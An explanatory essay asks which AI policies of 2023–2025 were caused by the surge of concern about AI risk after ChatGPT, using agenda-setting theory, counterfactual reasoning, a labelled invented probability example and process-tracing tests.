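# Which AI policies did the 2023 surge of concern about AI risk cause?

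## The 2023 surge and the policies credited to it

The 2023 surge is the rise in public and government attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) between 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and early November 2023, when the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. During those eleven months and for about two years afterwards, governments adopted laws, orders and declarations on AI, and AI companies set up safety teams. Journalists and scholars have credited many of these measures to the surge. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because some of the measures were in draft or in force before ChatGPT was released.

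### The events of 2023

ChatGPT let anyone with a browser talk for free with a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible text of its own. TIME's review of the year's AI policy reported that it had over a million users within five days. OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, but mostly to software developers.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was markedly more capable than its predecessors. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if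 the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. The signatories also called for an AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm. These proposals look much more like later legislation than the pause does.

On May 1st, 2023, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 16th, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. On May 30th, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and other experts signed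 it, as did the chief executives of the leading AI companies, whom any new law would bind.

Governments began to respond in the spring, when Britain announced an AI task force and the G7 group of large democracies started talks on the technology. Their more prominent moves came between June and November. In June Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, said he would push for comprehensive AI legislation, and he later held a series of "AI Insight Forums" for politicians and their staff. In October António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named the members of an advisory body on AI. On 30 October President Biden signed a 63-page executive order that covered the most powerful systems as well as jobs, civil rights and privacy. Two days later, officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met company executives and researchers at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration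 on the risks of powerful AI. The leading companies published descriptions of their safety policies for the meeting. TIME reported that many of these policies fell short of the practices the British government had recommended beforehand; for example, none of the companies let safety testers check its models' training data.

The table lists the main measures that people credit, wholly or partly, to this run of events.

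| Measure | First public proposal | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China | August 2022 (letters to the chip makers Nvidia and AMD) | October 2022; tightened October 2023 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Political agreement December 2023; in force August 2024 |
| US executive order on AI | July 2023 (White House announced that it was drafting one) | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
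| G7 code of conduct for AI developers (Hiroshima process) | May 2023 | October 2023 |
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023 (UK announced the summit) | November 2023 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 (as a task force) | November 2023 |
| OpenAI's "Superalignment" safety team | July 2023 | July 2023; disbanded May 2024 |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2023 (outline); February 2024 (full bill) | Never; the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
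| California's SB 53 | Early 2025 | September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 |

The first chip controls came nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the surge could have influenced only their later tightening. The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT, but individual clauses can be much newer than the proposal. The final text's extra duties on models trained with a very large amount of computation therefore need to be dated separately. Even if a clause was first proposed publicly during the surge, officials may have been working from older drafts.

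### Two simple stories

At the end of 2023, TIME credited these policies to the surge, writing that rapid progress in AI and "dire warnings from its creators" had set off a reaction in capitals around the world. Scholars have made more careful versions of this claim. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concluded that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, one that people had come to describe as a threat to humanity. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix*, places the first international initiatives devoted specifically to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in the controversy that followed ChatGPT's launch. These initiatives were the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the British summit. An initiative specifically about generative AI seems unlikely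 to have taken that shape much earlier.

The other explanation is that the policies were coming anyway. The EU had been negotiating its AI law for more than a year and a half when ChatGPT appeared. The US federal government had also been working on AI. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that it had collected between 2016 and 2020. On this view, officials had already noticed that AI was growing more important every year, and the excitement of 2023 gave them a larger audience for work they would have done regardless.

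Schiff found that the federal documents included little about events or statistics that would highlight social and ethical concerns, so the US government had an AI strategy but not much of a case for restraining AI. The documents show that AI policy existed before the surge. To show that the 2023 executive order was already on its way, we would need more specific evidence, such as an earlier draft with similar provisions.

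Both stories are based on facts. Proponents of each treat its facts as ruling out the other story, but political scientists who study how issues reach governments have good reason to doubt that they do.

### How attention becomes policy

Governments face far more problems than they can deal with. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) separates two questions that follow from this: why only some problems reach the agenda, and why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach it. A surge of attention is most directly relevant to the first question.

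The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described policymaking as three streams that run separately most of the time. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists inside and outside government write and circulate. The politics stream contains the party balance, interest-group pressure and the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in getting a change onto the agenda. They persuade others that the proposal they already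 favour solves the problem currently getting attention.

Policy solutions often come before officials' attention to a problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to lurch to another problem before anyone has had time to consider options from scratch, so a solution may have to be ready in advance. They add that many windows of opportunity open, and most close unused. *What does policymaking look like*, a 2023 post on the British government's Public Policy Design blog, compares policy entrepreneurs to "surfers riding a wave, not controllers of the sea". The comparison suits 2023 fairly well. The Future of Life Institute played no part in ChatGPT's success, but it had been concerned with AI risk for years and could publish a letter within days of GPT-4's release.

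The problem, policy and political streams did not meet in Congress. It passed no comprehensive AI statute before the 2024 election, even though senators were aware of the problem, the majority leader wanted a law, and the Senate had held months of forums.

Kingdon's scheme is so loose that almost any adopted policy will fit it in hindsight, since an adopted policy always has some problem, some proposal and some political support behind it. A review of more than 300 articles that applied the scheme, cited by DeLeo and colleagues, found that researchers used the same terms but defined them differently. An investigator can use the scheme to decide where to look, but finding its three streams in a case proves very little about what caused the policy.

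#### Focusing events

Kingdon thought that statistics and reports were seldom enough to make a problem suddenly prominent, and that problems usually need a push from what he called a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) starts from Birkland's own 1997 definition, under which a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects or could affect a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time.

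ChatGPT easily qualifies as a focusing event on Kingdon's wording, since a minister could try it at a desk. It is a borderline case on Birkland's. The release was sudden, and officials heard about it when everyone else did, but it destroyed nothing, and the harms people feared from it were spread across whole societies. Someone persuaded by the extinction statement would say the release revealed the possibility of future harm, while someone who found the statement far-fetched would see a popular product launch. The warnings may therefore have helped turn the release into a focusing event, which is one reason the release and the warnings are hard to separate.

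DeLeo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about COVID-19. The pandemic was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts, and it was not confined to one area, so it did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event. Yet it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the American press, which shows that an event can dominate an agenda without meeting Birkland's conditions. But most of what researchers know about focusing events comes from oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and similar events, and may not apply well to a chatbot.

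Some of those findings are still useful as warnings. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups often respond by trying to widen the issue or contain it. Events can also dominate the agenda without changing the law, as American school shootings usually do. According to the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience of a problem accumulates. That is a reason not to credit any single event of 2023, such as the pause letter or Hinton's resignation, with the policies that followed.

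#### Long stability and short bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then a few change drastically. Cairney (2011) explains the mechanism in *Punctuated Equilibrium*. Senior politicians cannot follow everything, so they leave most subjects to small groups of officials and interest groups. These small groups keep control by agreeing on what the problem is and presenting it as technical or dull, which gives outsiders little reason to interfere. When a subject gets more attention, presidents and prime ministers take it up, as do new committees, courts and agencies. More people then take part and describe the problem in new ways, and the original group may lose control of it altogether.

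In 2023, AI policy, which had largely been left to technology officials and standards experts, reached Biden, Sunak and Guterres. The shift was uneven, though, and heavy press coverage of a risk is poor evidence that politicians have taken it up. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary results were that academics were steering the debate about AI while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

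Kingdon also gives a different impression from Baumgartner and Jones of how long a burst can matter. Kingdon's windows shut quickly, but Baumgartner and Jones hold that an event can start an "explosive process" after which policy may take a very long time to settle again. New York's RAISE Act became law two years after Bletchley. On Kingdon's account, one would look for a new cause in 2025, while on Baumgartner and Jones's, the act could count as a late product of 2023. The second reading is easier to abuse, because if the burst has no end date, every later AI law can be credited to it.

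### Why both stories can be true of one policy

Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled its oil. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spill broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The accident caused the act in the sense that most people care about, even though an oil-spill law was already under way.

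If Kingdon is right about the order of events, officials who act during a burst of attention normally turn to proposals that already exist. An older draft is therefore weak evidence either way, though people often cite one as proof that the surge did not matter. We would expect to find one whether the surge rescued the policy or the policy was already proceeding on schedule. Adoption soon after the surge is weak evidence for the same reason. Better evidence would be whether the proposal was stuck or moving in the autumn of 2022, and whether officials changed its text or timetable afterwards.

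Publicity in 2023 drew attention to many proposals, but governments' choices among them depended more on what they were able to do and what was politically acceptable. The Future of Life Institute wanted a six-month moratorium, Altman wanted licences, and others preferred voluntary commitments, reporting rules or public testing bodies. No government imposed the moratorium, although the letter proposing it was among the most widely discussed documents of the year. Biden's order relied heavily on instructions to existing departments to write guidance and reports, which a president could give without Congress.

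The EU's AI Act was almost certain to pass in some form, but its contents could have been quite different. The rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, were undecided until very late. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on these models, and negotiations stalled. The supporters of stricter rules won in December.

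### The firms' own gain from the surge

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (*Policy and Society*) that the surge also helped the companies that regulators would have to restrain. They treat the launch of ChatGPT and the rapid spread of generative AI as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power in the largest technology firms.

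In a poster on the project, Khanal and colleagues describe how large firms influence each of Kingdon's three streams. Firms affect which problems people notice by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and controlling the platforms and advertising on which journalism depends. They influence which solutions are proposed because they own the digital infrastructure, which makes solutions built on their products look cheap and practical to officials. In politics, they lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. The paper adds a fourth stream, technology, in which the firms pursue their own interests rather than innovation for its own sake. Kingdon assumed that the streams run largely independently. If one group of companies is active in all of them, that assumption fails, and the same companies can help define the problem and then supply the solution.

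It is easier to show that large firms have influence than that ChatGPT increased it. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* recounts one of the paper's examples, Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had raised concerns about the risks of new kinds of AI. The dismissal shows a conflict of interest in corporate research, but it happened in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it has no bearing on whether the surge made things worse. Khanal and colleagues had also finished writing by March 2024, too early to see how most of the measures in the table would turn out.

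Lobbying figures give some support to the idea of an increase. In *Generative Influence*, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and put the growth over three years at nearly 170 percent. The group says the vast majority represented corporate interests and concludes that they effectively throttled federal regulation. The count supports the claim about corporate interests much better than the claim about throttling regulation, because lobbyists go where legislators are active, and their numbers would rise whether or not they were succeeding.

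In a sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) go further and argue that the largest firms can change how policy windows emerge and who exploits them, though institutions and politics limit this power. Taeihagh told his university, NUS, in *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* that he and his colleagues had expected more clashes between firms and governments but instead saw a move towards "symbiosis". He also thought a public backlash could still stop the firms from getting their way.

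If they are even partly right, a list of measures adopted after November 2022 leaves out some of the surge's effects, because it omits bills that newly prominent companies helped to weaken or stop. California's SB 1047 is an obvious candidate. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it before the governor vetoed it, and without the surge there might have been neither the bill nor so much industry effort against it.

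## Stating the causal question

People who agree on every date and document can still disagree about whether the 2023 surge caused the EU AI Act, because the claim can mean different things. It could mean that Europe would have had no AI law without ChatGPT, which is almost certainly false. It could also mean that the law's rules for general-purpose AI models (its name for foundation models) would have been weaker if nobody had warned about extinction, which might be true. A clear causal claim has to specify the cause, the outcome, and what the world would have been like without the cause. It is best to specify these before looking at the evidence, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the version the evidence supports.

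### Which cause

"The surge" covers several possible causes. The capability shock is the effect of people seeing and using ChatGPT and GPT-4, apart from anything campaigners or experts said about danger. For example, a minister might be startled by how well a chatbot drafts a speech. General attention is broader and includes press coverage, hearings and constituents' letters about any aspect of AI, such as jobs, copyright or cheating in schools. Catastrophic-risk advocacy means public warnings and lobbying about mass-casualty misuse, loss of control or human extinction. It includes the extinction statement and much of the pause letter, though the letter also covered propaganda and unemployment.

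Earlier risk concern means the people, institutions and proposals focused on severe AI risk that were in place before 30 November 2022. It is not part of the surge, but the two are easy to confuse because many of the same organisations were active before and after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT prompts a minister to ask for ideas, and an official takes up a proposal that a think tank published in 2021, the text comes from earlier risk concern, but the capability shock prompts its use.

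Which cause to study depends on the purpose of the study. A foundation deciding whether to pay for more public campaigns needs an estimate of what the advocacy achieved. Someone forecasting how parliaments will react to the next jump in AI capability needs an estimate of the capability shock's effect. An estimate for the surge as a whole doesn't help either of them much.

### Which outcome, and by when

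A cause can change whether a policy happens (an existence effect), when it happens (a timing effect), or what it contains (a content effect). One event can have a large effect of one kind and almost none of another. ChatGPT probably affected the content of the AI Act much more than its existence. It is much less clear whether the Bletchley Park summit would have happened without the surge. Content effects can strengthen or weaken a policy. For example, lobbyists attracted by the surge may have weakened a bill.

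Timing effects can decide whether a policy accomplishes anything. Federal departments had nearly fifteen months to carry out Biden's executive order on AI before his successor revoked it. If Biden had signed it a year later, they would have had less than three.

Without a deadline, it is impossible to separate causing a policy to exist from causing it to happen sooner, because nearly any policy would have happened eventually over a long enough period. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the example of the claim that there would have been no war in 1914 if the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand. That could mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it could mean peace for the summer or for several years. The claim that there would have been no executive order without ChatGPT is just as ambiguous, because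 the answer may well depend on whether the deadline is the end of 2023 or the end of Biden's term.

The amount of detail in the outcome also matters, and Levy recommends a moderate amount. Nothing that happened in 2023 was needed to produce "some regulation of AI somewhere", but almost everything was needed to produce the exact wording of one paragraph, including who was in the room in Brussels on a particular night. An outcome such as "a legal duty on developers of the largest models to report safety tests, adopted by the end of 2024" is specific enough to argue about.

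### The world without the cause

The but-for test is to ask whether an outcome would have occurred without its supposed cause. Lawyers use it to decide who is liable for an accident, and the German sociologist Max Weber recommended a version of it to historians in 1905. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (Reiss 2009) describes Weber's procedure, in which the historian imagines one fact changed and then uses general rules of experience to judge whether to expect the same result.

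Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that people who want to explain a single event have little choice but to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause, an exercise many historians consider idle. A researcher with thousands of cases can measure how often a cause and an effect occur together, but there was only one 2023, with far too many possible causes to separate using a single case. Fearon describes two options for this situation. One is to find real cases that resemble this one but lack the cause, for instance by comparing countries or technologies. The other is to imagine this case without the cause and argue about what would have followed, using known facts and well-supported generalisations about how people behave.

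Both the claim that the surge caused some policies and the claim that it caused none depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody has observed. Saying that it caused none implies that the same policies would have been adopted anyway.

#### What else would have to change

Fearon's main requirement is cotenability, a concept he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The other facts on which the argument relies must still have been possible if the altered fact had been true. In a well-known failure to meet this requirement, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that nineteenth-century America would have grown nearly as fast without railways, partly because other technologies, including the motor car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster, a social theorist, replied that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways, so Fogel's assumptions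 were not cotenable.

A similar problem arises in AI policy. Suppose we ask what governments would have done about ChatGPT if nobody had worried about severe AI risk before November 2022. OpenAI's founders gave the possible dangers of AI as one reason for starting it in 2015. Without that worry, there might have been no OpenAI, and so no ChatGPT for governments to respond to.

Fearon adds that a critic of a counterfactual must show that altering the fact in question would also have changed something else that affects the outcome. Saying that the fact could never have been different is not a valid objection. For example, suppose someone asks what would have happened had Geoffrey Hinton stayed quiet. A critic could reasonably object that he would have stayed quiet only if the models had been less impressive, in which case ministers would have been less impressed too. Replying that Hinton was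 always going to speak out would not meet Fearon's requirement.

#### Changing as little as possible

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed the minimal-rewrite rule, under which a counterfactual should change as little known history as possible. The rule limits only the change itself, and the consequences can be enormous. Levy gives the example of Al Gore winning the 2000 US presidential election, which would have required changing only a few ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 fails the test, because whatever made it democratic would have changed many other things too. A counterfactual is better still if decision-makers came close to choosing it.

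A delayed release of ChatGPT does quite well by this standard, since companies often postpone products. In this scenario, OpenAI would have released ChatGPT on 30 November 2023, after the Bletchley summit, and GPT-4 would also have come out a year later than it did. The pause letter could not have appeared in the form we know, because it used GPT-4 as its benchmark. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so its staff and outside testers would still have known what was coming, and some of them might have warned the public.

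In one counterfactual, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear on schedule but nobody publicly warns of catastrophe. Hundreds of researchers signed the extinction statement, and it is hard to suppose that they all stayed silent without also changing what they believed. A smaller change is to suppose that the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had no money for campaigns in 2023. That removes the two best-known documents and leaves the technology unchanged, but journalists would still have asked Hinton and Sam Altman about the dangers, and both would probably have answered. The effect of the two documents is therefore much easier to estimate than the effect of all the warnings.

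In a counterfactual, the reason for a change can matter as much as the change itself. If OpenAI postpones ChatGPT because testers find it dangerous, the delay itself becomes a warning. If OpenAI postpones it because Google launches a chatbot first, the public is shocked by the capabilities of Google's chatbot instead. For this reason, Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, objects to asking only what would have happened without some event. The question should also specify exactly what takes the event's place.

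Virmajoki also thinks scholars worry too much about whether the altered fact was plausible. To find out whether a policy depended on ChatGPT, we can stipulate a change that affects ChatGPT directly and affects the policy only through ChatGPT. The change doesn't have to be likely. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and brings a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, which shows that the barometer doesn't cause storms.

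Reiss shows how the search for a plausible change can mislead a historian. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler in 1938. Neville Chamberlain would never have done that, so Khong replaced him with a more hawkish prime minister such as Winston Churchill. But Churchill would probably also have rearmed Britain faster, which could have changed the course of the war whatever Britain said at Munich. Someone who removes the AI warnings by imagining weaker AI models makes the same mistake, because some of the effect would come from the models. The minimal-rewrite rule still helps keep the imagined world close to one we know something about, but it needs a second check that the change affects the outcome only through the cause being studied.

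#### Would something else have done the same job?

Levy sets out eight criteria in all. Clarity, the minimal rewrite and cotenability are the first three. The others are:

- consistency with generalisations that have support outside the case;
- accuracy about conditions at the moment when the two histories part;
- a short distance between cause and effect;
- attention to later events that might put history back on its old course;
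- comparison with rival counterfactuals.

Meeting the demand for accuracy takes a lot of work. To judge whether a President Gore would have invaded Iraq, the political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded. The equivalent for the AI Act is to find out who was negotiating it in November 2022, what they wanted, and how far they had got.

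For ChatGPT, the most important criterion is probably whether other events would have put history back on course without it. Histories often cite a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. The same may be true of chatbots. Google had shown off its conversational model LaMDA in 2021, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, but neither company had given the public open access. If one of them would have done so by the spring of 2023 anyway, ChatGPT brought the shock forward by only a few months. But Google hurried its public chatbot out partly because ChatGPT was so popular, so we can't assume it would have released it as early without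 ChatGPT.

### When more than one cause was enough

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Suppose that a government would have set up an AI safety institute after its ministers tried ChatGPT, even without any warnings, and would also have set one up in response to the warnings, even without ChatGPT. The but-for test then gives the absurd result that neither caused the institute, because it would still exist if either one were removed, even though it would not exist if both were.

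Reiss concludes that historians who use the test are looking for difference-makers, which are not always the same as causes. Suppose the Greek victory over the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC saved Greek culture, but the Athenians would otherwise have fled to Sicily and kept it going there. Then the battle saved Greek culture but made no difference to whether it survived. Reiss still defends the search for difference-makers, because people who ask about the importance of a person or the effectiveness of a policy usually want to know what difference they made. A donor who paid for AI warnings wants to know this too, because if ChatGPT would have led to the institute anyway, the donor could have spent the money on something else.

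Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) offers a more permissive account, in which a cause is typically an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In Mackie's example, a short circuit burns down a house. The short circuit was insufficient because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. It was non-redundant because those other conditions would not have been enough without it. The whole set was sufficient for the fire but unnecessary, because houses also catch fire in other ways.

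For the AI Act's clause on general-purpose models, one such set might consist of ChatGPT, a bill already under negotiation, and members of parliament willing to amend it. ChatGPT can be an INUS condition of that clause even if some other combination of events could also have produced it. The possibility of another cause therefore does not show that ChatGPT had nothing to do with the clause.

The INUS account does not fully solve the problem of overdetermination. Before calling a factor the cause on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that no other sufficient set of conditions was complete at the time. If two sets were complete, we can credit only the two together. In practice, the account gives us a list of things to check when someone claims that one factor was enough. For example, the warnings could lead to the safety institute only if a minister was willing to act on them. If the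 only willing minister became willing by using ChatGPT, then the warnings alone were not enough, and this is not a case of overdetermination.

Sometimes one cause produces an outcome before a rival cause can, which philosophers call pre-emption. *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (Jeong 2025) applies recent philosophical work on actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event, to the writing of history. It treats a historical claim about causes as a claim about both what happened and the specific alternatives to it. Jeong recommends stating those alternatives when readers might otherwise compare an event with what it pre-empted. ChatGPT could matter very little if the alternative is a Google chatbot three months later, and a great deal if the alternative is no popular chatbot before 2025.

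Jeong also proposes a sequence of counterfactual tests for cases where two or more earlier events seem to have played a similar role. For 2023, the sequence would at a minimum remove ChatGPT alone, then the warnings alone, then both.

### An invented example

Suppose that a clause requiring safety tests of large AI models has the following chances of passing. The numbers are made up.

| | No warnings | Warnings |
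|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 0.8 |

With both the warnings and ChatGPT, the clause has a probability of 0.8. Without the warnings, the probability falls to 0.7, so they appear to add 0.1. Without ChatGPT, it falls to 0.5, so ChatGPT appears to add 0.3. These effects sum to 0.4, but the two together raised the probability by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8. The but-for test therefore does not attribute the remaining 0.1 to either one.

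If we instead start from the world with neither cause, ChatGPT alone adds 0.4 and the warnings alone add 0.2. These sum to 0.6, which is now more than the effect of adding both. The two causes are partial substitutes in this example, because whichever comes first produces some of the effect that the other would have produced.

One way to make the two contributions sum to the total effect is to average each over the two possible orders. The warnings add 0.2 if they come first and 0.1 if they come second, for an average of 0.15. ChatGPT adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35. The two averages sum to 0.5. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the gains from joint projects. It is a reasonable convention for sharing a bill, but these events happened in only one order. ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement,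 and in that order ChatGPT adds 0.4 and the warnings add 0.1.

All of this assumes that we can remove ChatGPT and keep the warnings. If nobody would have issued the warnings without ChatGPT, then removing it takes us from 0.8 to 0.3. ChatGPT's effect is then the full 0.5, and the warnings' effect is still 0.1, because they were one of the ways ChatGPT had its effect.

So the same table can put the warnings' contribution at 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, and ChatGPT's anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A "share of credit" depends on what we hold fixed when we remove the cause. If someone says that the warnings deserve 30 percent of the credit for a law (0.15 out of 0.5), we should first ask which of these calculations they did.

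Fearon points out that to claim one cause mattered more than another, we need to compare at least two counterfactual worlds, one with only the first cause and one with only the second. Here these are the worlds at 0.7 and 0.5, so ChatGPT mattered more. Every calculation above gives this ranking, and rankings will often be easier to defend than shares.

Suppose we already know that the clause passed, and that neither cause ever blocked a clause that would otherwise have passed. The chance that this clause would have failed without the warnings is then about 13 percent (0.1 divided by 0.8). The chance that it would have failed without ChatGPT is about 38 percent (0.3 divided by 0.8), and the chance that it would have failed with both absent is about 63 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8). If we call something a cause when the outcome would more likely than not have failed without it, then the two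 together caused the clause, but neither did separately.

### Is this guesswork?

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, and critics since have complained that people invent the alternative history that suits them. In *The specter of irreparable ignorance*, DeMartino (2021) argues that the past is in one respect as uncertain as the future, because a claim about what caused a past event depends on a fictitious story about what would have happened otherwise. He criticizes economists who stress uncertainty for often treating only the future as unknowable.

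Levy largely accepts this, and says that predicting the result of an altered fact involves the same problems as forecasting. These problems grow as the prediction gets further from the altered fact. Suppose someone argues that without ChatGPT there would have been no pause letter, so no Senate forums, so less interest in AI among California's legislators, so no SB 1047, and so no SB 53 in 2025. Each step sounds convincing, but if each of the five is 80 percent likely given the previous one, the whole story has only about a one in three chance of being right.

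Counterfactual claims about short causal chains are much more reliable than claims about long ones. A researcher asking whether a committee would have added a clause in June without an event in March has to consider only a few people, a few months and a text that existed in March. Fearon likewise expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for small causes, such as specific decisions, than for large ones, such as nationalism. By that reasoning, "Would this clause exist without the pause letter?" is a better question than "What would AI policy look like if nobody feared AI?"

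Claims about timing are even easier to check, because governments publish timetables that can be compared with what happened. If a ministry promised before ChatGPT's release to deliver a bill in autumn 2023, and did so, it is hard to argue that the surge sped it up. Dates can also rule out causes. The British government announced its AI task force in April 2023, so the extinction statement of 30 May cannot have caused its creation. The statement could have influenced the summit that the government announced in June, depending on when officials began planning it.

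## Testing a claim with dates, documents and testimony

Dates can rule out a cause, but they can't show that an earlier event led to a decision, because many other events also came before it. To learn more about a single case, political scientists use process tracing, which tests a causal claim by looking for the traces that each possible cause should have left. *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2012) illustrates the idea with a row of fifty dominoes lying flat on a table. The first domino may have toppled the rest, someone may have bumped the table, or the wind may have blown them over. Even if nobody saw them fall, someone in the next room may have heard a run of clicks, and dominoes that knocked each other over may lie differently from dominoes that fell when the table was bumped.

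### Writing down the rivals

A researcher first lists the explanations that could be true, then works out what evidence each would have left, and only then checks for that evidence. People often read the documents first, then ask which explanation fits, and settle on the one they already favoured.

Suppose that in October 2023 a government publishes a bill with a clause requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests. A campaign group says the government included the clause because of the group's open letter of March 2023. The country, the bill and the letter are all invented.

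| Explanation | What it should have left behind |
|---|---|
| The letter prompted the clause | No such clause in drafts from before March; officials discussing the letter in the spring; a clause close to the letter's requests |
| Officials were already planning it | A draft or work plan from 2022 that includes it; a timetable that stayed the same in 2023 |
| Ministers wanted it after using ChatGPT | Ministers asking for new rules between December and March |
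| Officials copied another country's rule | Definitions or numbers that match the foreign text; contact between the two ministries |

Bennett and Checkel advise considering a wide range of rival explanations, drawn from academic theories, the views of specialists and journalists, and the participants' own understanding of what they were doing. A researcher can add a new explanation partway through, but the evidence that suggested it can't also be used to test it, so the researcher has to work out what else it implies and look for that.

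### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence by whether it would certainly exist if an explanation were true, and whether it would exist only if the explanation were true. Together these two distinctions give four kinds of test. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) and *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney 2012) refined them.

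A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. A suspect who was elsewhere is eliminated, but being in the state proves little, because many other people were there too. The claim that the open letter produced the clause faces a hoop test of this kind, which it passes only if no draft from before March contains the clause. If a January draft contains it, the letter did not put it there. The letter may still have prevented the clause from being deleted later, but that is a different claim and needs its own tests.

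Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only somewhat. A suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shot is probably guilty, but many murderers get rid of the gun. The equivalent here would be an April email in which the official drafting the bill pastes in a paragraph from the letter and proposes turning it into a clause. If no such email exists, the letter may still have influenced the bill, because the official could have made the proposal by phone.

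A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, as when a bank's camera films the face of every robber. A complete record of who made each change to a bill, and why, might provide such a test of where a clause came from. Collier warns that single tests this decisive are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can sometimes achieve the same result.

The weakest kind of evidence is the straw in the wind, which makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Collier takes examples from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies. The stable dog stayed quiet that night, which suggests that it knew the intruder but doesn't prove it. A minister's mention of the open letter in a speech is similarly weak evidence that the letter influenced policy, because ministers often mention what is in the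 news.

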